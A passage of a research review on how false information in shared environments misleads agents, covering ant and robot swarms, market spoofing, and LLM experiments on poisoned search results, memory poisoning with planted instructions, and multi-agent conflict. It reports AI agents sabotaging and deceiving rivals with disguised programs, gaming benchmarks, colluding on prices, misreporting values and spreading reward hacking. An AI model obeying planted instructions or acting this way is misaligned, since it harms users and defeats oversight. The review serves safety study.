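| 3.13% | At the normal rate | 0.14 | Just over 8 |
| 12.5% | Five times faster | 0.12 | Almost 8 |
| 50% | Never | 0.02 | 0.35 |

At best, the warnings restored a little over a third of the normal harvest. The defence failed in the extreme case, where the warnings evaporated but the false trails remained. The detractors never laid false warnings, but a detractor able to make the warning scent could probably use it to turn ants away from real food.

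### A shared ledger for robots

The ants' trails don't show which ant laid them, so a colony cannot exclude the ants that lay false trails. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (2020), Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo gave robots a record that identifies who made each entry. The simulated robots had to agree on an estimate from their separate sensor readings, and some were "Byzantine", meaning faulty or hostile.

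The robots shared a ledger called a blockchain. Each robot kept a copy, and no single robot could change past entries. A program stored on the ledger, called a smart contract, averaged the readings and discarded outliers. When all the robots were honest, this worked as well as existing methods. It also reduced the influence of Byzantine robots and stopped Sybil attacks, in which one robot pretends to be many robots.

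Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, added a requirement that robots deposit tokens to submit an estimate of how much of the floor is white. A robot earns tokens if its estimate is close to the swarm's average and gets no reward otherwise. Byzantine robots eventually run out of tokens and can no longer submit estimates. The method worked with up to 24 physical robots.

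But a robot can earn tokens by agreeing with the others, whether or not they are right. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested the scheme in swarms that new robots could join. The true share of white floor was 25%, and the contract accepted estimates within 10 percentage points of the current average. The swarm withstood robots that always reported 0% when they joined a healthy group one at a time. It failed against robots that reported 9 points below the average, because the contract accepted each report and the average sank towards zero. It also failed when half of the original swarm was hostile, because the average was then so low that the contract rejected correct readings from honest newcomers as outliers.

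In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots trained a shared model and earned tokens for useful contributions. Hostile robots could contribute honestly at first, then spend their tokens to steer the model. Hostile robots in groups of three or more consistently earned more tokens than the honest robots.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot makes its own list of suspects by a method the others cannot see, and the swarm expels any robot named on at least half of the lists. A newcomer can vote only after submitting a minimum number of valid estimates. In one test, the researchers kept adding hostile robots to a healthy swarm of twelve. When newcomers could vote after one estimate, the hostile robots took over and voted out the honest ones. With a minimum of ten estimates, hostile robots still peaked at about 80%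 of the swarm, but their share fell below a third once the researchers stopped adding them.

### When readers stop trusting what they read

Agents can protect themselves from a poisoned environment by ignoring it, but they then lose the information it held. Wang and colleagues measured this loss by letting traders choose their strategies again after a spoofer began placing fake orders. In one volatile market with 65 traders, about a third read the order book before the spoofer arrived and none did afterwards. The traders' total gain fell by about 5%. This entire loss came from giving up the information, because fake orders have no effect on traders who ignore the book.

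In most settings, reading the order book was still worthwhile. In the calmest market with 65 traders, between 71% and 95% of them read it when there was no spoofer, depending on the equilibrium, and 70% read it when there was one. Because so many traders kept reading the book, the spoofer could still mislead them. A market can therefore remain open to manipulation even when each trader who reads the book is making a sensible choice.

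Warnings and votes can also turn readers against honest writers. When Aswale and colleagues gave their ants too little patience, the ants doubted good trails and collected between 1 and 5 pieces of food each, compared with just over 8 at the best setting. The voting robots sometimes expelled honest members. They tested for collusion partly by checking for nearly identical estimates, but honest robots also give similar estimates once they are close to the right answer.

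### Simple agents and known lies

The agents in these simulations follow fixed rules or choose from a short list of strategies, so an ant cannot inspect a trail's history, and a trader reading the order book cannot ask why someone wants 200 units. The researchers also knew in advance what the lie would be, such as a large fake bid, a food trail that leads nowhere or a wrong number, and designed the remedy to fit it. For example, ignoring orders at the second-best price works because fake orders are most effective there. No comparable rule exists for a web page or a code repository, where a false entry can take almost any form. The percentages also depend on details such as how fast a scent evaporates, so they cannot be used to predict how many bad agents a real system could tolerate.

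In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 legitimate trading tasks in 1,680 sessions of a simulated market and checked their orders against rules for detecting spoofing and similar conduct. Neither model triggered a spoofing alert. The only alerts came from trades in which a model accidentally bought from itself, which Sonnet did in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without controls or a reminder about conduct. Such trades can also mislead, because they make the market look busier than it is.

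When the researchers asked Sonnet to design spoofing strategies that would evade the rules, it refused all 240 times. That result covers only one model and one prompt, and a simple search program found strategies that did evade the rules. A separate detector trained on examples flagged all 2,400 of the search program's test sessions, but also 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions.

Prices in this simulator responded to the order book by a preset formula, so the experiment tested how language models place orders and provides little evidence of how easily a spoofer's orders would mislead them. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) raises a further possibility that its experiments did not test. If many language-model traders read the same news and react alike, they could place and cancel orders together and create a false impression of demand, even if none of them meant to deceive.

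## Experiments that plant false information in shared memory and tools

Unlike the simulated ants and traders, a language model can read almost anything, so researchers have to test what it will treat as true. They plant a falsehood in something the model reads, such as a search result or a stored note, and compare its behaviour with how it behaves when the material is accurate.

### False search results and fake papers

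Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, start with a formal description. An agent A receives a question q and reads the environment e, which is everything its tools return. An adversary changes the environment by some rule τ, so the agent reads τ(e) instead of e. The change counts as an attack if it alters the agent's answer:

A(q, τ(e)) ≠ A(q, e)

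The adversary cannot change the agent's instructions or inner workings. The agent can look for inconsistencies in what it reads, but it has no second source to consult. Many real agents can check further by opening another website or rerunning a test.

Developers give agents search tools partly to stop them inventing facts. An agent that trusts its search results invents less, but it also repeats any false information someone has planted in them. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Grounding Paradox". They add that training makes the problem worse by discouraging models from disputing the material they are given.

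The experiments tested false content and false structure. For false content, the researchers asked agents to judge 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset, and made one, three or five of every ten search results false. For false structure, they asked agents to review the research on a topic, using a copy of a real network of 9,878 academic papers. They had added fake papers that cited one another, so an agent that followed the references got stuck in a loop even if it believed nothing false.

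Five models from 2024 gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time when none of their search results had been falsified. The error rate rose to 40.2% when one result in ten was false, 55.8% when three were and 57.9% when five were, so an attacker gains little by planting more than three. Planted text misled agents more often when it was written in the neutral tone of a news agency than in a scholarly or gossipy style.

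Zhan and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models. The table covers the four developers that had a model in both rounds. Half of the search results were false, and the verdict figures exclude cases in which the agent declined to judge.

| Older and newer model | Wrong verdicts | Runs that entered a loop of fake papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2%, then 26.3% | 25.3%, then 58.0% |
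| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 58.0%, then 39.1% | 94.6%, then 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.2%, then 52.4% | 74.7%, then 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 | 76.2%, then 46.5% | 96.1%, then 99.0% |

All four newer models resisted false content better. With false structure, GPT improved greatly and Claude got worse, perhaps partly because it used its tools more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed references in only about a quarter of its runs, and it entered a loop in 51% of those. Llama 3, the fifth of the older models, followed references in only 8 of 450 runs and got trapped in 7 of them, so its low rate of 5.6% is weak evidence of resistance.

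The paper concludes that resisting false content and resisting false structure are separate abilities, and that models strong in one are often weak in the other. A statistical test supports the first claim, since the features that predicted one kind of failure barely predicted the other. The table shows little sign of a trade-off, though. Among the older models, Claude did best on both measures and Qwen did worst on both.

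Someone could also make agents reject a true claim by rewording it to sound tentative. Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims phrased cautiously ("results suggest") and 6.8% of the same claims phrased confidently. Cautious phrasing did not help them spot false claims. This evidence is weak, because each model's error rate changes in steps of about seven percentage points, which implies only around fifteen claims per model.

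### Wrong answers that agents could have corrected

An agent that believes a false search result may have had no way to tell it was false. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, separated such cases from avoidable errors. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a second agent that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations, then altered the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer. When the altered output was plausible, the models passed it on in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations.

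The researchers had also asked the models each question three times without a tool. When a model got a question right at least twice, it still adopted the false answer in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of cases. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the plausible false search results, and did so in 33–40% of cases where they had answered correctly on their own.

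In their written reasoning, some models questioned the tool's output and sometimes even stated the right answer, but they then gave the user the false one, usually without a warning. *Under the Influence* (2026) similarly reports that six leading models followed advice from a malicious adviser even though they could judge the adviser's intentions accurately when asked. These agents could often tell that something was wrong but, unlike the wary reader in the signal-jamming model, did not correct for it.

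Models accepted a false calculation much more often when it came from the tool than when the user supplied it.

### The stages of memory poisoning

A false search result usually affects one task, but a false memory can affect every later task that calls it up. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a memory into six stages:

1. **Write:** the agent records something it has read, heard or done.
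2. **Store:** the memory system compresses the entry, files it and merges it with others.
3. **Retrieve:** a later task calls the entry up.
4. **Execute:** the entry affects what the agent does.
5. **Share and propagate:** the entry spreads to other agents, users or tasks.
6. **Forget and roll back:** someone tries to remove the entry and repair the damage.

Damage can begin without an attacker. In one experiment that the survey describes, agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Damage can also remain after its source is deleted. In another experiment, deleting the harmful procedures an agent had learned helped little, because the agent had already built new procedures on them. Deleting the new ones as well recovered more of the lost performance, but not all of it.

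A planted entry has to survive several stages before it does any harm, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Published success rates often cover only part of this chain. Lin and colleagues cite an attack that worked in 76.6% of cases where the agent retrieved the planted entry, but in only 35.6% of all attempts. For this reason, they warn against comparing rates from different experiments.

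### One planted instruction in five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a planted instruction through these stages. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each 3 to 60 tasks long. The agent carried nothing from one task to the next except what its memory system supplied. During the first task, the researchers added one instruction to a tool's output, such as to transfer ten dollars to a certain account or recommend a particular hotel. They added nothing afterwards, so the instruction could reach later tasks only through memory.

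The table gives results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The last column shows results after another model rewrote the instruction to suit the memory system.

| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Same, with rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
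| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

The systems differ in what they keep and what they show the agent. Mem0 keeps short facts that a language model extracts from each task, and this extraction dropped the planted instruction in about 40% of runs. Graphiti almost always kept the instruction, but it shows the agent facts about how people and things are related, not the full record. In one banking run, its record contained the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned for a later task did not include it.

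A-MEM returns notes on whole tasks, so a planted instruction comes back with the rest of the note. Memora returns facts together with the records they came from, so retrieving a harmless fact can also bring back a poisoned record. Letta shows the agent a core memory before every task. In one run, a planted instruction to send an email entered the core memory after the first task and was still at the top of the list before the twentieth. The systems also return different amounts of material, so the table compares complete products and cannot isolate the effect of one design choice.

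The agent obeyed the instruction immediately in 21–25% of runs. It obeyed less often in any single later task, but there were many of these, and with A-MEM it obeyed in at least one in 46% of runs. An agent that obeys may also record what it did, which puts a new copy of the instruction into memory. When a later task retrieved poisoned material from A-MEM, that material included such copies about 40% of the time.

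A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the instructions over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from separate practice tasks. With Letta, the chance that the agent would obey a retrieved instruction rose from 24% to 64%. Most of that gain came from more persuasive wording, because Letta retrieved the instruction only slightly more often.

The attack succeeded less often when the memory also held harmless conversations. In 31 sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the researchers first added about 48 such conversations per sequence. The agent then obeyed the attacker in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta, compared with up to 14.3% without the conversations. Even so, the agent took at least one harmful action in 45% of runs with Memora.

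With these fuller memories, A-MEM and Memora retrieved the planted instruction most often. They were also best at answering questions about the old conversations, with 77% and 75% of answers correct, against 64–70% for the other three. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. The Grounding Paradox thus applies to memory as well as search, because a system that recalls more is both more useful and more exposed.

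### A false claim stored with a team's success

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tests the effect of a false statement of fact, which an overseer might be slower to spot than an unexplained bank transfer. Three agents answer a multiple-choice question, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. The team's shared memory keeps the discussion of every question the team gets right, and shows relevant discussions when a similar question comes up. One of the three agents is hostile and helps the team answer earlier questions correctly, but adds a false remark that bears on a later one.

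The main results cover questions that the team answered correctly without an attack. On medical exam questions, the false remark entered memory in 98.5% of cases, was retrieved every time, and led to the intended wrong answer in 80.3% of those cases, so the attack succeeded 79.1% of the time overall. The overall rate was about the same on questions about common misconceptions but only 32.5% on reasoning questions, where the agents could work out the answer themselves.

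Two comparisons show how much the planted memory contributed to the attack's success. When the hostile agent made the same claim openly during the later medical question, with nothing planted in memory, the attack succeeded in 11.9% of cases. When the claim was in memory and an honest agent had replaced the hostile one, the attack still succeeded in 49.3%. On one question, about drugs for a patient with heart disease, an honest agent used its own knowledge to refute the claim when it was made openly. When the claim was in memory, an honest agent chose the wrong answer even though it acknowledged the evidence for the right one.

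This supports the distinction between a message and an entry in a shared file. The honest agents treated the claim as one colleague's opinion when it was made openly, but in the shared memory it appeared as part of a past success. The success showed only that the team's answer had been right, and nobody had checked the extra remark. Labeling each stored remark with the agent that made it might have restored some of the doubt.

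The stored claim did not always work better than the open one. With G-Memory, a more selective memory system, the attack succeeded in 22–40% of cases, and on questions about common misconceptions the open claim worked better (25.3%) than the stored claim did without the hostile agent (13.9%). The main experiments used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and ran each condition once.

### A hostile agent on a planning blackboard

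On a blackboard, agents read one another's proposals while they are still planning, so a false entry could spoil the plan directly. In *Terrarium*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a test environment around shared blackboards. In the main test, ten agents schedule meetings. Each knows only its own preferred times and priorities. They post messages on the blackboards and then choose time slots. A score from 0 to 100 shows how well the timetable suits everyone, relative to the worst and best possible ones. Without an attack, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 81.8.

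One hostile agent on the blackboard lowered the score to 81.7. An outside attacker who could tamper with any of the messages lowered it to 80.8 with one intervention and 79.1 with three. Scores varied by between five and ten points from run to run, so these drops could easily be due to chance. The paper says that a single hostile agent can "misalign the entire system", but later calls the impact of these attacks relatively weak, which fits the figures better. The hostile agent might still have gained something for itself. The score adds up everyone's satisfaction, so moving one meeting to suit one agent would barely change it.

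Two other attacks on the same system always worked. An agent that was told to keep a colleague's private details secret revealed them when another agent tried to get them. An attacker could also send the agents more text than the model could process, which caused an error in all 30 runs. Neither attack requires an agent to believe something false. In this test, extracting secrets from the agents or stopping their work was easier than misleading them into a bad plan.

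### Finding one liar among four scouts

The blackboard attackers faced no risk of being caught. A reader with several sources can sometimes catch a liar by comparing them, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of this. A listening agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but eventually a lie contradicts an honest report.

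Anthropic compared its models with two rules: "Trust everyone", which averages all the reports, including the liar's, and "Learn who lies", which ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and identifying the liar perfectly.

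The listener has advantages that readers of a shared environment often lack. It knows which scout sent each report, gets several accounts of the same facts, and hears from the same scouts repeatedly. The agents that read the online shop's status file had only a single line that didn't name its author.

### Heeding one agent with the decisive fact

In another of Anthropic's experiments, a group does worse if it dismisses a lone dissenter. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the wrong option. Further facts, each known to only one agent, should settle the matter in favour of the right one.

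Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. A review of human studies, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that these groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows. They are also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all have every fact. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapted the design for language models and compared groups of agents with a single agent that had all the facts.

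Anthropic made the same comparison and ran 400 discussions per model. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of discussions, compared with only 17–36% for the other models. Four agents tossing coins would give the right option at least three votes 31% of the time, so discussion was of little or no benefit to most groups of the other models. The percentages do not show whether the agent with the decisive fact failed to press it or the others failed to listen.

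### Why more suspicion is not simply better

Mythos 5 did well on both the scout and hidden-fact tests, so a model can both spot liars and heed a lone dissenter. But a general instruction to distrust other agents would help the listener but hurt the group. Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on the source and the situation, noting that courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

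Making agents suspicious can also hurt their performance when nothing is false. Zhan and colleagues told agents to examine tool results critically, which cut the success rate of false content from 41% to 14% but also cut the share of tasks that agents completed with accurate tools from 83% to 54%. Yang, Song and colleagues told agents to verify results, which reduced the use of false results while largely preserving accuracy with correct ones. The loss in performance seems to depend on whether the instruction gives agents a way to act on their doubts.

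*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) measures whether models check their partners at the right times. In each of 324 scenarios, a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on its work or pay for a test. The rules state all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. A test is worth buying only if its result could change the decision and would save more than the test costs.

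GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5–81.5%. In 32 scenarios where testing was a waste of money, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Across all the models, more than half of the unnecessary tests could not have improved the next decision even if they had been free. Models also skipped tests that were worth buying, so the same model can be too suspicious in one situation and too trusting in another. An agent reading a web page has a harder task, because it isn't told how often such pages are false or how much harm a mistake would do.

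### How often, and how well fitted

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged for there to be a falsehood, either directly or through scripts, so the results don't measure how often a real agent would encounter one. With A-MEM, agents obeyed the plain planted instruction in 21% of later tasks. If only one agent in a thousand had such an instruction in its memory, and its tasks were otherwise similar, that rate would produce about two harmful actions in every 10,000 tasks.

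Most of these experiments also did not tailor the planted material to its readers as well as an attacker could. Ahn and Chang filled in a fixed template and did not refine it after seeing how the agents responded. In the MemoryDojo experiments, agents obeyed more often after the instructions were refined, with all five memory systems. A patient attacker could therefore do better than most of these figures suggest, especially one who could practise on a copy of the agent. But real attackers may know less. Ahn and Chang's hostile agent had the team's question and the wrong answer to promote in advance, and few outsiders would have that much information about another company's agents.

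These tests also don't show whether an agent would plant false information on its own initiative. Finding that out requires experiments in which the agents choose how to treat one another, such as the one in which Anthropic gave three agents conflicting goals for the same software.

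## Experiments in which agents interfere with or copy one another

Anthropic designed its conflicting-goals experiment after noticing similar behaviour in real use. In each run, three copies of one Claude model were each told to convert the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. These goals were incompatible, and at first no agent knew that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

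All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. Some disabled the others' accounts or wrote programs that repeatedly shut down whatever a rival had started.

Some of this sabotage relied on misleading traces. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust service identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the program guarding the TypeScript version would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent made a program that shut down rivals' work look like a routine system monitor. Agents also planted harmful code that appeared to belong to another agent, which could have led the victim to retaliate against the wrong agent.

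The Opus 4.6 agent wrote down its purpose, whereas in the status-file story nobody could tell from the file whether the tester meant to deceive. The agent's plan was deceptive by the definition Ward and colleagues proposed, because the agent wanted a rival's program to accept something false and would not have needed the disguise if its service had been safe.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by whether the conflict ended by force (one agent locked the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up), or by truce (all three agreed on a way to stop). Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or had not ended after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

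The agents often made peace through the environment they had been fighting over. They left apologies in shared files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their harmful programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a program it had disguised.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended, and some were hostile before that. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. The experiment shows that these models will deceive one another in such a conflict, but Anthropic did not publish how many runs included a disguise, so it is unclear how often they do.

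A truce could also leave the agents' users worse off. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The test results may all have been accurate even so. The other two agents accepted defeat and gave up the work their users had asked for.

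Anthropic suspects that a truce depends partly on whether a model considers what the other agents want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this. The Mythos models, despite their general ability, were often quick to lock out their rivals.

### Harm without deceit

Agents can also ruin a shared environment without misleading anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

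Anthropic attributes such failures to similarity between agents. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so if one chooses badly, the others probably will too. In an experiment where 30 agents built a game together, 18 gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. A forum where agents can agree on rules might help, although Anthropic expects that to depend on the model and its instructions.

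Agents acting as sellers caused a different kind of harm, at their customers' expense. Three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, which is an example of stigmergy. The prices on the board were real and the sellers read them correctly, so a check for false entries would have found nothing.

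In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with three sellers who could message one another. Each item cost the sellers 10, and the lowest price won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. None of the instructions mentioned coordination. The sellers colluded in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five when the instructions also advised them to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the instructions added a patient personality. Five runs are too few to rank the instructions, but they show that sellers with identical instructions may compete in one run and collude in another.

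### A partner who alters the map

Huang and colleagues also tested whether an agent would falsify information that a partner needed. Two agents explored a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. In each round, one agent, which could see the whole map, received four target squares and reported their values to its partner. The partner chose a square first, and the informed agent then chose from the rest. Both agents had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

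The informed agent misreported 72 of 128 values (56%), and did so in all eight runs. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In one round it did both, and the partner took the square worth 1 and left the square worth 2. With honest reports, the partner would presumably have taken the better square. The team would have scored 3 either way, so the lie only moved a point from the partner to the informed agent.

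Huang and colleagues interpret these small changes as an attempt to stay believable, just as the writer in the signal-jamming model prefers a modest shift. A simpler explanation is that swapping the two highest values was enough to change the partner's choice. The partner could not see the map, so it could not have detected a larger lie.

The false report in this game was a message to a single partner, so the experiment shows little about how readers treat a shared map. It does suggest why an agent might falsify such a map. The instructions rewarded the agent for its own score and included no penalty for lying. All eight runs used the same two goals, so they do not show whether the agent would have lied without the second goal.

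### Keeping tokens from a common pool

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) systematically varied the instructions. One of their six tests is a game in which six agents each receive 20 tokens per round for eight rounds. Each agent privately decides how many tokens to put in a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 and divided equally among them. With a multiplier of 1.8, each agent ends the round with 36 tokens if everyone contributes everything. If one agent instead keeps its 20, it ends with 50 and the others end with 30 each.

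The agents could also send private messages, promise contributions and accuse one another of freeloading. The researchers tested one agent at a time alongside five cheaper models, and measured the share of its tokens that it kept. Their instructions ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it:

- Grok 4 kept nothing when the instructions forbade manipulation and 96% when they permitted it.
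- Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 99.7% when it had permission.
- Llama 3.3 70B kept 42% even when the instructions forbade manipulation.

Instructions about manipulation had 3.1 times as much effect as the next strongest factor, how strongly the instructions stressed the rewards. The size of the multiplier mattered least. But the measure mixes selfishness with deception, because an agent that keeps its tokens without having promised to give any has not misled anyone.

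Incentives mattered more when they were part of the scoring. In a bargaining game where agents could lose points for overstating how much they valued something, that penalty had the largest effect. In tasks where models had a reason to misstate facts, such as selling a product with known defects, the main factor was how much honesty conflicted with success. The map game is similar to these tasks because the informed agent would have lost points by being honest.

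A model's behaviour in one test poorly predicted its behaviour in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each of the first five tests by how much they manipulated when they had permission. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A model that makes truces over a server would therefore not necessarily report a map honestly.

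### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

An agent can also lead others to break their rules just by leaving its work where they can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

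Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of visible tests, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the faulty test or report it. Writing code to produce the wrong answer counted as cheating.

Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' latest submissions. An automatic check labelled each one "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The labels matched the test results, but "accepted" made a forbidden solution look approved, much as "passed" made an unfinished payment check look complete.

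When working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat later cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Nobody had planted the first cheats in these teams. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty.

Vaid traced those first cheats to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is labelled accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty file without the sentence.

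Most of the later experiments used planted records so that Vaid could change one feature at a time. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna. Because they come from several of these experiments, small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
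| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
| The same, plus a warning from an honest agent in the team chat | 21% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and it also shows agents that read it a method that works. The drop after the audit note supports the first explanation, and the high rate without any label supports the second. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw its verdicts cheated. Rejecting a bad entry but leaving it in the file therefore gives only partial protection. Vaid did not test whether deleting it would work better.

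Agents also copied a cheat much more often when another agent had written it (48 of 84) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). Experiments that use hand-written falsehoods may therefore underestimate how much agents could pick up from one another.

The effect on later work depended on how much context the agent carried over. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference disappeared.

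### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others submitted honest work. The submissions were unlabelled. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

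Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because cheating neighbours were not assigned at random after the first round. Part of the gap could come from something else neighbours shared, such as seeing the same honest attempts fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

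On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks involved cheating, although a planted cheater was present there too. How far cheating spread therefore depended heavily on the task.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depended on the model. Seeing one increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, whose weights anyone can download. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

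*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a randomised test in which peers made much less difference on average. The share of agents that cheated was 62.9% with a silent peer, 66.2% with a peer that encouraged cheating and 55.7% with an honest peer. Results differed greatly between models. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did, so a peer could hardly change their behaviour. A peer matters most to a model that might or might not cheat on the task. Among DeepSeek agents, 78.3% cheated with a silent peer, 98.3% with one that encouraged cheating and 45.0% with an honest one.

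### When copying grows and when it fades

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) worked out when cheating should spread or die out. They trained small models until those models cheated on coding tests, then gave the models' work to 14 other models as examples. Unlike Vaid's problems, these coding problems had correct solutions that could pass the tests.

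Suppose that a small share x of the passing solutions in circulation are cheats, and each agent reads k of them before writing its own. The chance that exactly one of the k is a cheat is roughly kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent copies a lone cheat successfully, and u the chance that it passes honestly when it has seen no cheats. For each attempt, the next round then contains about kθx new cheats and u honest passes. Dividing one by the other gives the new share of cheats, which is R times the old share, where

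R = kθ / u

A small share of cheats grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. For example, R is 0.625 when agents read five solutions, copy a lone cheat 10% of the time, and can solve 80% of the tasks honestly. If the tasks are harder and agents can solve only 20% of them honestly, R rises to 2.5. The formula assumes that agents pick their examples at random and never start cheating on their own.

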